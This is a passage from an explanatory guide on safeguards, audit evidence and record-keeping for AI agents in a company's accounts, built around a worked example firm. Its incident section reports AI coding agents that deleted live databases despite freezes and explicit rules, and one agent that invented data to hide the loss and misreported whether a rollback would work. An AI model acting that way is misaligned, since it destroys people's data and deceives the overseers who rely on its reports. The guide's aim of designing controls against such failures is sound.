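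Notes can contain mistakes too, so the agent should not be able to edit its own rules. At Tarnside, the agent could start each morning from the same written instructions and use its notes only for unfinished work. It would then have to look up a supplier's history again, which costs a little more.

### Agents that damaged live business systems

None of the best-documented failures comes from an audit. They come from software development, where companies have given agents wide powers over live systems.

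In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from the software company Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, adds that the agent invented data to cover up the error. The entry describes the data loss as permanent, but Lemkin later reported recovering the data with a rollback that the agent had said would not work. The freeze was only an instruction and left the agent able to delete the database.

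Alexey Grigorev lost a live database in February 2026 while an AI agent was cleaning up after an earlier mistake. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes the incident. Grigorev had let Anthropic's Claude Code run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform relies on a file that lists what already exists, but Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so the agent began to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. But the agent then loaded the old file, which listed the live systems of an online course platform, and ordered Terraform to destroy everything on the list.

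Grigorev discovered the data loss when the course website went down. The database, which held two and a half years of students' work, was gone, along with its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traces the failure to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. An accounting agent could fail similarly if it used an out-of-date list to remove its own duplicate entries.

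In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026) records a 30-hour outage.

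Railway, the hosting company, gave its own version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. On the user's computer, the agent had found a login token that gave access to the whole Railway account. People who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, and the deletion took effect at once. Railway recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands. Tarnside should look for the same gap in its accounting system, because an "undo" button on a clerk's screen may not work on actions the agent takes through its connector.

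Newer models have not ended these failures. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov) reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

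These cases are weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes, because dramatic failures attract attention. Most accounting errors are also harder to notice than these failures. A website's owner can see that it is down, but a company can operate for months with a £5,000 invoice missing from its ledger.

### Estimating the loss

Tarnside can estimate the harm from letting an agent act without review by multiplying four numbers:

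loss = actions per day × share wrong × days until found × cost of each

Suppose the finance agent automatically held every payment it flagged at the loose alert setting. It would stop 49 payments a day, 40 of them valid and worth a total of £200,000. If nobody reviewed the holds until the end of the week, Tarnside would by then be withholding £1 million from suppliers it should have paid.

Tarnside would still have the £1 million, so the loss is much smaller. If each wrong hold costs £20 in phone calls and apologies, the total is £4,000. Wrong reversals can cost more, because they take longer to find and to trace through other records. In the table, we assume that Tarnside finds them after 20 working days, when suppliers' statements arrive, and spends £50 correcting each one.

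| Action without review | Actions per day | Share wrong | Days until found | Cost of each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every flagged payment, loose setting | 49 | 82% | 5 | £20 | £4,000 |
| Reverse every flagged invoice, strict setting | 17 | 59% | 20 | £50 | £10,000 |

The estimate of how often the agent is wrong should come from its own results at Tarnside, and published tests give reason not to assume that the rate is low. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks that included reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 56.4% on the experts' grading criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 passed 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model passed more than 2.6% of them all eight times. Developers have released stronger models since July, and a whole task is harder than a single hold.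 Still, the results show why one successful trial is weak evidence that an agent will get the same task right again.

The number of days is often the easiest factor to reduce. Reviewing daily instead of weekly cuts the first loss in the table from £4,000 to £800 without changing the agent. The cost of each error is harder to estimate because it rises once other people have used the wrong figures.

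Whether an AI agent is worth adding to an audit can depend on the cost of a false finding. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) created tax filings for invented Brazilian companies, planted errors in them and priced the results of AI audits. A missed error cost the expected fine and unpaid tax, and a false finding cost R$250 of professional time. In one exploratory experiment with 60 companies, adding an agent to a strong set of fixed rules caught nine more real errors but also produced 123 false findings. The combination cost slightly less on average than the rules alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. That advantage would disappear if a false finding cost more than about R$581.

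A false alert takes up a reviewer's time, and a false automatic hold also delays a supplier's payment. An agent may therefore be worth running if it only sends alerts, but not if it acts on every one. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, fixed rules alone did better than any agent. On clean documents, the rules left an average expected loss of R$108 per company, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent. Errors that an exact rule can describe, such as a changed bank account, are therefore better candidates for automatic action than suspicions raised only by a language model.

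### Caps on unreviewed actions

A cap stops the agent from acting once a set number of its actions are waiting for review. A cap of ten holds at £5,000 each limits the total held to about £50,000, however long the reviewer is away. The agent can keep sending alerts, but it cannot place another hold until someone reviews one of the ten.

The cap should apply to unreviewed holds as well as holds per day. An agent that may place ten holds a day could place 50, worth £250,000, in a week without a review. The cap also needs to limit total value, because ten invoices of £50,000 would total £500,000. Tarnside could set this limit at £50,000 and send any payment that would exceed it to a person.

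A cap also means the agent stops fewer wrong payments. If it holds the first ten payments it flags at the loose setting, on average about two will be for wrong invoices. The other seven wrong invoices it finds that day will get only an alert. A fraudster who knew about the cap could use it up by submitting ten odd-looking invoices in the morning, then send the false one in the afternoon. Tarnside can reduce this risk by reserving half the holds for payments to changed bank accounts and alerting a manager as soon as the cap is reached.

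Caps set at each company do not fully protect against a fault that many companies share. If all 200 wholesalers in the earlier example had the same £50,000 cap, a bad update could still hold up £10 million in total. That is far less than £2 billion, but it could be serious for a small supplier that several of the wholesalers use.

### Drafts and reversing entries

The safest way for an agent to make a correction is to draft it for review, because a wrong draft does no more harm than a false alert if the reviewer catches it. Drafts must stay out of balances and reports, because another agent might otherwise treat one as a real entry. A "post all" button removes most of the protection that review provides.

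When the agent does post a correction, it should add a new entry, called a reversing entry, instead of editing or deleting the old one. The table tracks the amount Tarnside owes for the two packaging invoices if the reversal turns out to be wrong.

| Date | Entry | Change | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Clerk books INV-1047 | +£5,000 | £5,000 |
| 10 March | Clerk books 1047/A | +£5,000 | £10,000 |
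| 11 March | Agent reverses 1047/A as a duplicate | −£5,000 | £5,000 |
| 18 March | Clerk cancels the reversal after the warehouse confirms a second delivery | +£5,000 | £10,000 |

Anyone who reads the ledger can see what happened, who did it and when. Each reversal should include the number of the entry it cancels, the agent's version and a link to its evidence.

A reversing entry corrects only the ledger, not figures already copied into a spreadsheet. If Tarnside has closed its books for March, the correction will appear in April, and both months may be wrong unless someone adjusts the reports. Reversals also add entries, so a test that counts purchases must exclude them.

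### Snapshots and backups

A snapshot is a copy of records at one moment. If Tarnside takes one before the agent starts a batch, staff can compare the records before and after and find every change. It is usually better to correct the affected records, using the snapshot as a reference, than to restore the whole ledger from it. Restoring Monday night's copy on Wednesday evening would erase two days of everyone's work, including about 4,000 invoices worth £20 million.

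Restoring the agent to an earlier state is also often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 of the 95, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

A restored agent can also repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments, because restoring it removes its memory of them without undoing them. Giving each request a unique reference may not prevent this, because the language model writes the request again and may word it differently. The connector should build the reference from the invoice number and the type of action. It can then refuse a second reversal of invoice 1047/A, however the agent words the request, unless a person has cancelled the first.

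Backups protect against the loss of a whole system if the agent can't delete them too. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026) recommends keeping them on disconnected drives. Someone also has to check that the backups work. After losing the course database, Grigorev set up a nightly test that restores the latest backup, runs a simple query on it and keeps the restored copy for a day.

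### Automatic stops and the off switch

An automatic stop halts the agent when its behaviour reaches a fixed limit. KPMG recommends such "circuit-breakers", and also that people be able to shut an agent down. At Tarnside, the rule about changed bank accounts would have held 400 payments last year, an average of 1.6 a day. If suppliers changed their bank details independently of each other, the agent would reach eight holds in a day by chance about once in 15 years. Eight would therefore be a sensible limit for this rule, although a bank merger could trigger a stop by changing many suppliers' details at once.

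A limit on volume will not catch an agent that makes one wrong reversal every day. Tarnside needs other triggers for errors that build up slowly, such as reviewers overturning three actions in a row, a ledger total that does not match the agent's, or a second correction to the same invoice. Every extra trigger will also cause some unnecessary stops.

Someone has to decide in advance what happens after an agent stops. The FRC calls these decisions "issue response rules", and they cover when to escalate a problem, how the system can fail safely and what it can do instead. If Tarnside's agent stops, its holds should stay in place until a person reviews them, since releasing them all might send money to a fraudster. The simple check for changed bank accounts should keep running without the language model.

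An agent that stops early must also not appear to have finished. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 runs in one collection ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the main agent. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. At Tarnside, a similar failure would be a daily report of "no errors found" after the agent had checked only 600 of the 2,000 invoices. The report should always include how many invoices were received, checked and left unchecked.

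An off switch lets a person stop the agent when no automatic limit has done so. ICAEW recommends building one into the infrastructure, outside the AI's reasoning, so that the agent cannot ignore it. Tarnside's switch could disable the agent's account in the accounting system.

Switching off the account may not stop everything. A supplier email may still be waiting in its two-hour queue, another program may hold a login that has not expired, or the accounting system may already have accepted a batch of entries. Tarnside could test the switch realistically by starting 20 reversals in a test copy of the ledger, using the switch after the fifth and counting how many more go through. It should repeat the test after any change to the connector, and at least one person on every shift should know how to use the switch.

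Even a perfect off switch is useless until someone notices the problem. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Only permissions, caps and delayed deletion can help against damage that fast.

### The cost of waiting

All these safeguards slow the agent down, and waiting can also cause a loss. Suppose the false packaging invoice enters the system at 16:50, ten minutes before the payment run. The agent detects that the bank account has changed and alerts the head of accounts payable, who is in a meeting. If the agent waits for an answer, the £5,000 may be paid out before one arrives.

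If p is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, F the loss if it goes out and H the cost of wrongly holding a valid payment, the agent should hold it when

p × F > (1 − p) × H

Of the 400 payments that the rule would have held last year, 390 were valid, so the chance of fraud, p, is about 2.5%. If Tarnside could recover none of the money, the expected loss from letting the payment through would be 2.5% of £5,000, or £125. The expected cost of holding it would be 97.5% of £20, or £19.50. The agent should therefore hold the payment, although it is very probably valid. On these figures, a hold is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.4%.

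The answer changes if a late payment would do more harm. If a haulier would cancel a delivery over an unpaid bill and the delay would cost Tarnside £400, the expected cost of a hold rises to £390. The agent shouldn't hold that payment automatically, but it should try to reach a second and a third person before 17:00. Tarnside can keep a short list of suppliers to treat this way, but the list should be confidential because a fraudster could use it to choose a company to impersonate.

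Holds cost much less when they are placed early enough for a manager to review them before the payment run. A payment that the agent holds at 10:00 and a manager releases at 15:00 still leaves in the 17:00 run. If nobody reviewed any holds before the run, delaying the 390 valid payments would cost Tarnside £7,800 a year, compared with the £50,000 it would lose by paying the ten fraudulent ones. A daily review removes most of the £7,800.

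The same reasoning usually favours waiting before a reversal. If invoice 1047/A is due on Friday and the agent finds it on Tuesday, Tarnside loses almost nothing by leaving the ledger £5,000 too high until a clerk has reviewed it. Acting first makes sense when waiting could cause a loss Tarnside can't recover and the action is easy to undo. Holding a suspicious payment usually meets both conditions, but very few ledger corrections meet the first.

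Outsiders can also misuse automatic holds. Someone with a grudge against a supplier could send Tarnside fake notices of new bank details every week, so that the agent keeps holding the supplier's payments. If the same supplier's payments are held repeatedly, a manager should ring the supplier and agree how it will confirm future changes.

### What to do after a wrong action

Suppose Tarnside later lets the finance agent reverse exact copies of invoices without approval of each one. On a Monday, a supplier of pallets installs new software that starts to reuse old invoice numbers. Several of its bills are for the same amounts as before, so the agent treats them as copies. On Thursday the supplier rings to ask about a missing £5,000. Tarnside should respond in this order:

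1. Stop the agent from acting. Someone on the accounts team disables its write permission and cancels any actions still in its queue. Nobody should ask the agent to repair the damage. Abdelwahab warns that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and may make things worse, and Grigorev lost the database during a clean-up.

2. Prevent any loss that could become permanent in the next few hours. If money had gone to the wrong account, this would mean ringing the bank at once, even before disabling the agent if only one person was available. Here, a clerk checks whether today's payment run leaves out other bills that are due and arranges to pay them.

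3. Save the evidence before correcting anything. Tarnside copies the affected ledger entries, the invoices, the agent's log, its instructions and its notes. It also records the versions of the model, software and connector. Restarting the agent may erase its working history, including any summary that changed its goal.

4. Find the first error and everything that followed from it. The supplier complained about one invoice, but staff should search for every reversal with the same cause. They find 12 since Monday, worth £60,000. They then check which reports and forecasts used the wrong balances. Tarnside also tells the company that supplied the agent, because other clients may have the same problem.

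5. Tell the people who rely on the figures. These include the finance director, the pallet supplier and anyone outside the company who received a wrong balance. The external auditor also needs to know, since the agent is one of Tarnside's controls. If the error exposed personal data, Tarnside may have a legal deadline for reporting it. ICAEW advises companies to prepare an escalation procedure and consider the legal consequences of a breach. If an external auditor's agent had made the entries, the firm would also have to follow the rules on breaches of independence.

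6. Correct the records with new entries. A person starts with any later adjustments that depend on the wrong reversals, then cancels the reversals themselves. It is sensible to correct one invoice and check the result before doing the other 11.

7. Compare the corrected balance with evidence from outside the agent. The supplier's statement should now agree with Tarnside's ledger. Running the agent's duplicate test again would prove nothing, because it would flag the same 12 invoices.

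8. Fix the cause and test the agent again before restoring its powers. The rule for exact copies should compare invoice dates as well as numbers and amounts, and the test set should include reused numbers. Tarnside could then let the agent prepare drafts for a month and allow it to post reversals again only if reviewers find no similar errors.

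## Using the agent's work as audit evidence

At the year end, the external auditor has to decide how far an opinion on Tarnside's records can rest on the agent's work. Suppose the auditor's agent has read all 500,000 of the year's invoices from the overnight copy, and the audit team has dealt with every alert. Whether this supports the purchases figure depends on what the agent compared, how well it compared them and whether anyone can check the work afterwards.

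### What makes evidence sufficient and appropriate

Auditing standards require evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The international standard, ISA 500, uses the same terms. Evidence includes information that contradicts management's figures, so an auditor can't ignore an alert that does so just because the other tests went well.

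According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the relevance of audit evidence depends on the design and timing of the test. Its reliability depends on where the information came from and how the auditor obtained it, including whether the company's controls over it work. A delivery note in Tarnside's warehouse system is relevant to whether the goods arrived, but it is less reliable if any clerk can edit it. A supplier's statement sent directly to the auditor is more reliable, but it can't show whether the price matched the contract.

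An agent's report of "no exceptions" is weak evidence by itself. In an article for CalCPA, California's society of accountants, Svetlana Gadzhieva writes that neither an AI-generated exception report nor a "green-lit dashboard" is enough without further evaluation. The auditor needs to know which documents the agent compared, whether they were reliable and how often the agent misses an error.

### What the US amendments require

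The PCAOB has amended AS 1105 and AS 2301, its standard on responding to audit risks, to cover "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company whose year starts in January they first apply to the 2026 audit. They would apply to Tarnside only if it came under PCAOB standards, for example by listing in the United States.

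When software picks out items in a test of details, the auditor must investigate whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or control deficiencies. Even if the client had corrected an error flagged by an alert, the audit team would still have to ask why the client's own checks had not caught it.

An auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes must achieve both. A search for duplicate invoices tests whether the ledger is right. If the auditor also wants it to show that Tarnside's clerks check invoices properly, the search must include evidence of what the clerks did, because a day without duplicates might only mean that no supplier sent one.

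The amendments also cover information that a company receives from outside and passes to the auditor electronically, such as suppliers' invoices and emails. The auditor must understand the source of this information and how the company receives, maintains and processes it (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must also test the information or the company's controls over it. At Tarnside, the auditor could ask a few suppliers for their own copies of invoices and compare them with the ones the agent read.

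None of this is specific to AI, and the SEC notice states the amendments do not focus on it. According to CalCPA, firms assume the older standards allow AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

The PCAOB has been researching auditors' use of technology since 2017. In May 2026 its new leaders kept only this project from the 2025 agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The project was still active in November. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* adds that staff plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and auditors, but it doesn't define the term or give a date for the guidance.

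### The international revision

In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) published drafts of three revised standards: ISA 500 on evidence, ISA 330 on responding to risks and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. The drafts are open for comment until 15 December, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final versions. These would take effect at least 18 months later, so a company whose year starts in January would probably first be audited under them for 2030.

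The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises the changes, including a requirement that auditors evaluate the relevance and reliability of information rather than consider them, as the present standard requires. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would use judgment about which ones matter for a test, and they would not have to consider the authenticity of every document. For the packaging supplier's invoice with the new bank account, authenticity matters most, because every figure on it may be accurate even if the invoice is fake.

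Draft ISA 330 would also let auditors rely on tests of controls alone in some lower-risk areas. The present standard requires other tests of every material balance. If Tarnside's finance agent checked routine stationery purchases, for example, the auditor might test only that agent. Auditors have traditionally tested an automated control a few times and assumed it works the same way until someone changes the program. That assumption is weaker for a language model, and the draft includes guidance on how new technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls.

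### Why testing everything is not always stronger

A sample can miss wrong invoices by chance. Testing all 500,000 invoices removes that risk but doesn't improve the test applied to each one.

Tarnside's agent compares each invoice with the delivery note in the warehouse system. Suppose a warehouse clerk enters false delivery notes for goods that never arrived, and these account for 2% of the year's invoices, or 10,000 invoices worth £50 million. The agent would pass all of them because the records agree. An auditor who chose 150 invoices at random and checked each delivery against outside evidence, such as the haulier's records, would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false delivery.

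The agent is a much better choice than a random sample for finding duplicate invoices, because it can compare each invoice with all the others. Tarnside books eight duplicates a day, or 0.4% of its invoices. A random sample of 150 invoices would include at least one duplicate only 45% of the time, and the auditor would still have to find the matching invoice among the other half a million.

Neither method would find a bill that Tarnside never booked, because both start from the invoices in its ledger. To find missing bills, the auditor has to start from something else, such as suppliers' statements or payments made after the year end.

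The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to quantify how persuasive an AI procedure is compared with a traditional one. The AI procedure doesn't have to be as persuasive as the one it replaces, but the firm's methodology must not overstate what the procedure proves, and the audit as a whole must still meet the standards. In the contract-review example, the firm decides how much assurance it needs about revenue and allows for the assurance its other procedures will provide. It then works out how good the tool must be at finding risky contracts.

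With the same approach at Tarnside, the agent would probably check every invoice for duplicates and wrong prices, while people would obtain outside proof of delivery for a sample. This would cost more than using the agent alone, but much less than having people check every invoice.

### When the agent finds the errors and the client corrects them

Suppose ten wrong invoices get past Tarnside's own checks and into the ledger every day, each overstating what Tarnside owes by £5,000. The external auditor's agent finds nine of them, and Tarnside corrects those. The auditor has to reach separate conclusions about the balance and about Tarnside's control.

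The balance may well be right, because the one error a day that remains adds up to £1.25 million over the year, below the £5 million the auditor treats as material. The auditor should allow for uncertainty in the agent's miss rate. If the agent caught 270 of 300 planted errors, its true miss rate could be as high as about 13%, and the remaining errors would total about £1.7 million. That is still below materiality, although the auditor has to add any errors found elsewhere in the accounts.

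Tarnside's control failed on all ten invoices. The auditor's agent is not part of that control, so the nine errors it caught are not evidence that the control works. Without the agent, the errors would have reached £12.5 million by the year end. The auditor therefore can't treat the control as effective when estimating the risk of misstatement, and has to rely on other tests. Under international standards, the auditor must also tell the board in writing about any significant deficiency.

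Tarnside corrected the errors promptly, which shows that its managers take errors seriously. But prompt correction and accurate final accounts aren't enough to justify a more favourable conclusion about the controls. Under the PCAOB's standard on auditing internal control, the severity of a deficiency depends on the misstatements the control could let through, whether or not any occurred. If Tarnside were a US public company whose auditor gave a separate opinion on its controls, that opinion could be adverse even though the opinion on the accounts was clean.

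Tarnside may have another control that would have caught the errors later, such as a month-end comparison of the ledger with suppliers' statements. If the agent reports errors before then, the comparison has nothing left to find, and the auditor can't tell whether it works. This is another reason to put ordinary errors in a periodic report and send it after the month-end comparison. If the comparison finds six of the ten daily errors, Tarnside's controls still let through four a day, or £5 million a year. That is better than finding none, but the potential error is still material.

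Tarnside could also repair its control during the year. If it restarted the nightly duplicate search in September and the search worked well until December, the auditor might conclude that the control was effective at the year end, the date a US opinion on controls covers. The repair would provide no evidence about invoices from the spring.

The conclusion about the control changes if the agent belongs to the finance department.

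| | External auditor's agent found nine | Finance department's agent found nine |
|---|---|---|
| Balance after correction | About £1.25 million of errors remain; not material alone | The same |
| Tarnside's control | Failed on all ten | Worked on nine and failed on one |
| What the auditor must do next | Report the weakness and rely on other tests | Test the agent and the people who approve its corrections before relying on them |

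### What to record

US standards for private company audits require working papers that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand. CalCPA points out that a note saying an AI tool was used does not meet this requirement. It also reports that PCAOB inspectors have criticised firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated the software, what data it used or how they evaluated false positives. The missing documentation is a deficiency even if the AI's results were correct.

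For the reversal of invoice 1047/A, a useful record would contain the following.

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Data as it stood | Both invoices, the order, the delivery note, the email and the ledger entries, as they were when the agent read them |
| Versions and settings | Model, instructions, agent software and connectors; how far back the duplicate search looked |
| Tool calls | Every search the agent ran, with its inputs, result and time, including searches that failed |
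| Alert | Its full text, when the agent sent it and who received it |
| Approval | Who decided, when, why, and which draft they saw |
| Change | The number of the reversing entry, who or what posted it, and the balance before and after |

Failed searches matter because a missing document and a lost connection can look the same in the log. If the log records only that the agent found no delivery note, nobody can tell later whether the warehouse had lost the note or the connector had timed out.

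The auditor should keep a copy of the data, because a link to Tarnside's live system would show today's supplier record, not the one the agent read in March. Storage space is rarely a problem. At 100 kilobytes each, a year's invoices would take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Privacy is a better reason to keep less data, because some invoices and emails contain personal details.

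The FRC suggests that a tool's output could include the chain of thought that led to it, which would help an auditor interpret the result. Like the explanation in an alert, the chain of thought cannot replace the source documents, so the record also needs those documents and the tool calls.

### Auditable Agents

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose judging an agent's records by whether a reviewer can tell from them what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the records since. The proposal concerns AI agents in general, not just those used in audits.

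Its most useful idea for Tarnside is that a missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a clerk may not approve the reversal of an invoice they booked. If the log records who approved each reversal but not who booked the invoice, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it has. Whoever designs the log should therefore list the fields needed to check each rule in the agent's written authority.

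The log should record the context of each approval. If it shows that a clerk approved a reversal at 11:00, it should also show whether another clerk had rejected the same reversal at 10:30 and the agent had then reworded the request and tried again.

Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds to each entry a hash of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider check the log without relying on the system that produced it. An auditor who relies on the finance department's agent should want level 3, because Tarnside controls the system that produces the log. Even a signed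 log can contain an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

The tests supporting the proposal each covered a different part of the problem. A scan of six open-source agent projects reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. Another test used software that checks each tool call before the agent carries it out and keeps a signed record. The software blocked all 48 attacks and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

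If Tarnside's agent made ten calls for each of its 2,000 daily invoices, the delay would total less than three minutes a day. But there would be 240 false positives a day, far more than the staff could review. The rules would first need adjusting to Tarnside's normal work.

A third test used statistical signals hidden in the wording to identify which agent had written each part of a text when the logs were no longer available. Under normal conditions, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. This fell to 21% to 25% in a harder test with all agent identities removed. These signals might help an investigation, but they can't replace a log.

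Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all three tools themselves and have not tested a complete audit on one working system. The results show that detailed, protected records are practical, but they don't show that auditors reach better conclusions with them. It is still sensible to ask a supplier to complete the paper's "Auditability Card", six questions about what an agent records and what happens if the logs are missing.

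### LEDGER

A complete log can be too long to use. If the agent makes 20,000 calls a day, a reviewer who wants to know why it treated 1047/A as a duplicate needs a quick way to find the few relevant calls.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that does this by working backwards from a conclusion. The software, also called LEDGER but unrelated to accounting ledgers, copies an agent's messages, tool calls and results as they occur. A language model then groups them into steps and links each claim to the documents, actions and checks behind it. At Tarnside, a reviewer could start from the claim "1047/A is a duplicate", open the supplier's email and see that the agent never asked the warehouse about a second delivery.

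Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two tasks, analysing air quality data and adding a feature to a software library. In the second, the agent's code passed its tests, and the agent then noticed a problem with missing data, fixed it and tested the fix. The final report mentioned one successful test run, but LEDGER showed that there were two and which part of the code each had covered. An auditor could use this kind of detail to see whether the agent had checked a correction or only the original entry.

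Neither demonstration involved a financial audit or measured whether reviewers found more errors or worked faster. The links are a language model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. An auditor can use such a map to find evidence but should rely on the original records.

### If the model changes during the year

Suppose the audit firm replaces the agent's model at the end of June. The old version missed one wrong invoice in ten, but the new one misses three in ten on Tarnside's invoices. Each version runs for 125 working days, in which the old one leaves £625,000 of errors undetected and the new one leaves £1.875 million. The total is £2.5 million, twice what the auditor would estimate by applying the January test results to the whole year.

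If the agent's model changes midway through the audit period, the auditor should treat the two halves as separate tests, each with its own miss rate and certification. The audit file should give the date of the change. The firm can also run a better new version on the first half's invoices if it kept the data as it stood at the time. If the new version is worse, the firm can go back to the old one, unless the model's provider has withdrawn it.

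If the changed agent belongs to Tarnside's finance department, the auditor has two versions of a control to test. Good results from the version in use in December are weak evidence of how the earlier version worked in March.

### If the agent gives a different answer next time

A language model may give different answers about the same invoice. Some models have a setting called temperature that can reduce this variation, but it may not remove it. The variation is less of a problem for alerts because the auditor can check them without using the model. If the agent flagged 1047/A in March, the auditor can keep that alert and check it against the two invoices and the email. Human auditors' notes also vary, and another auditor only has to be able to follow the work and judge the conclusion.

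Invoices that the agent passed are harder to verify, because there is no finding to check. The firm can run the same version again on a day's 2,000 invoices and compare the results. Suppose the first run raised 49 alerts, and the second repeats 47 of them, drops two and adds four. A person should look at all six differences. If one of the four new alerts is a real error, the first run missed it, and the auditor should consider whether the estimated miss rate is too low. Repeating the run can't reveal an error that the model misses every time, so the firm still needs planted errors and checks by people.

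If the agent's answer changes from run to run, that is also a reason not to rely on it. If the agent calls an invoice a duplicate in three runs out of five, a person should decide from the documents. The log should include every run, because rerunning the agent until it gives a convenient answer and keeping only that run would make the record misleading.

### What belongs in the audit file

The FRC lets a firm keep much of an AI tool's documentation centrally. In the board minutes example, the audit file records that the auditor used the tool to focus the review and how the output affected further work and conclusions. In the contract example, the file also records why the tool was suitable for this audit, which contracts the tool selected, the risk indicators in each contract, and the tests the auditor then carried out. In both examples, the firm keeps the rest of the documentation centrally.

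Neither example involves an agent that runs all year. The firm could reasonably keep anything specific to Tarnside's audit in the audit file and anything common to all clients in its central records.

| In Tarnside's audit file | In the firm's central records |
|---|---|
| Which tests the agent performed and why it was suitable | The agent's design and certification results |
| The versions used, with dates, and any changes made for Tarnside | The full instructions and software for each version |
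| Checks that each day's data was complete, and what the team did about gaps | How the standard connectors work |
| Alerts, supporting documents and how the team resolved them | Training and guidance for reviewers |
| Results of errors planted in Tarnside's data | Results across all clients |
| Conclusions about the balance and Tarnside's controls | Known faults and the firm's response to them |

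The complete activity log could be in either place, as long as the file identifies it and nobody can alter it. If the firm finds a fault that affected Tarnside, the audit team has to record its effect on Tarnside's results, even if there is already a central note about the fault.

Central records also reduce the work of explaining a model to inspectors. According to CalCPA, a PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors might ask firms to "turn over every rock" in their AI documentation, which could make AI procedures more expensive to defend than manual samples. A firm that uses one agent on 100 audits can explain the agent's design once. The draft of ISA 500 adds no documentation requirements, so firms will still have to decide how much detail is enough.

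The firm must keep the central records for as long as the audit files that depend on them. International standards generally expect firms to keep audit documentation for at least five years, and the PCAOB requires seven, but an agent may be in use for only a few months. Before the firm retires a version of the agent, someone should check that the firm has saved that version's instructions, settings and test results, and that an auditor can still open the logs without the software that created them.
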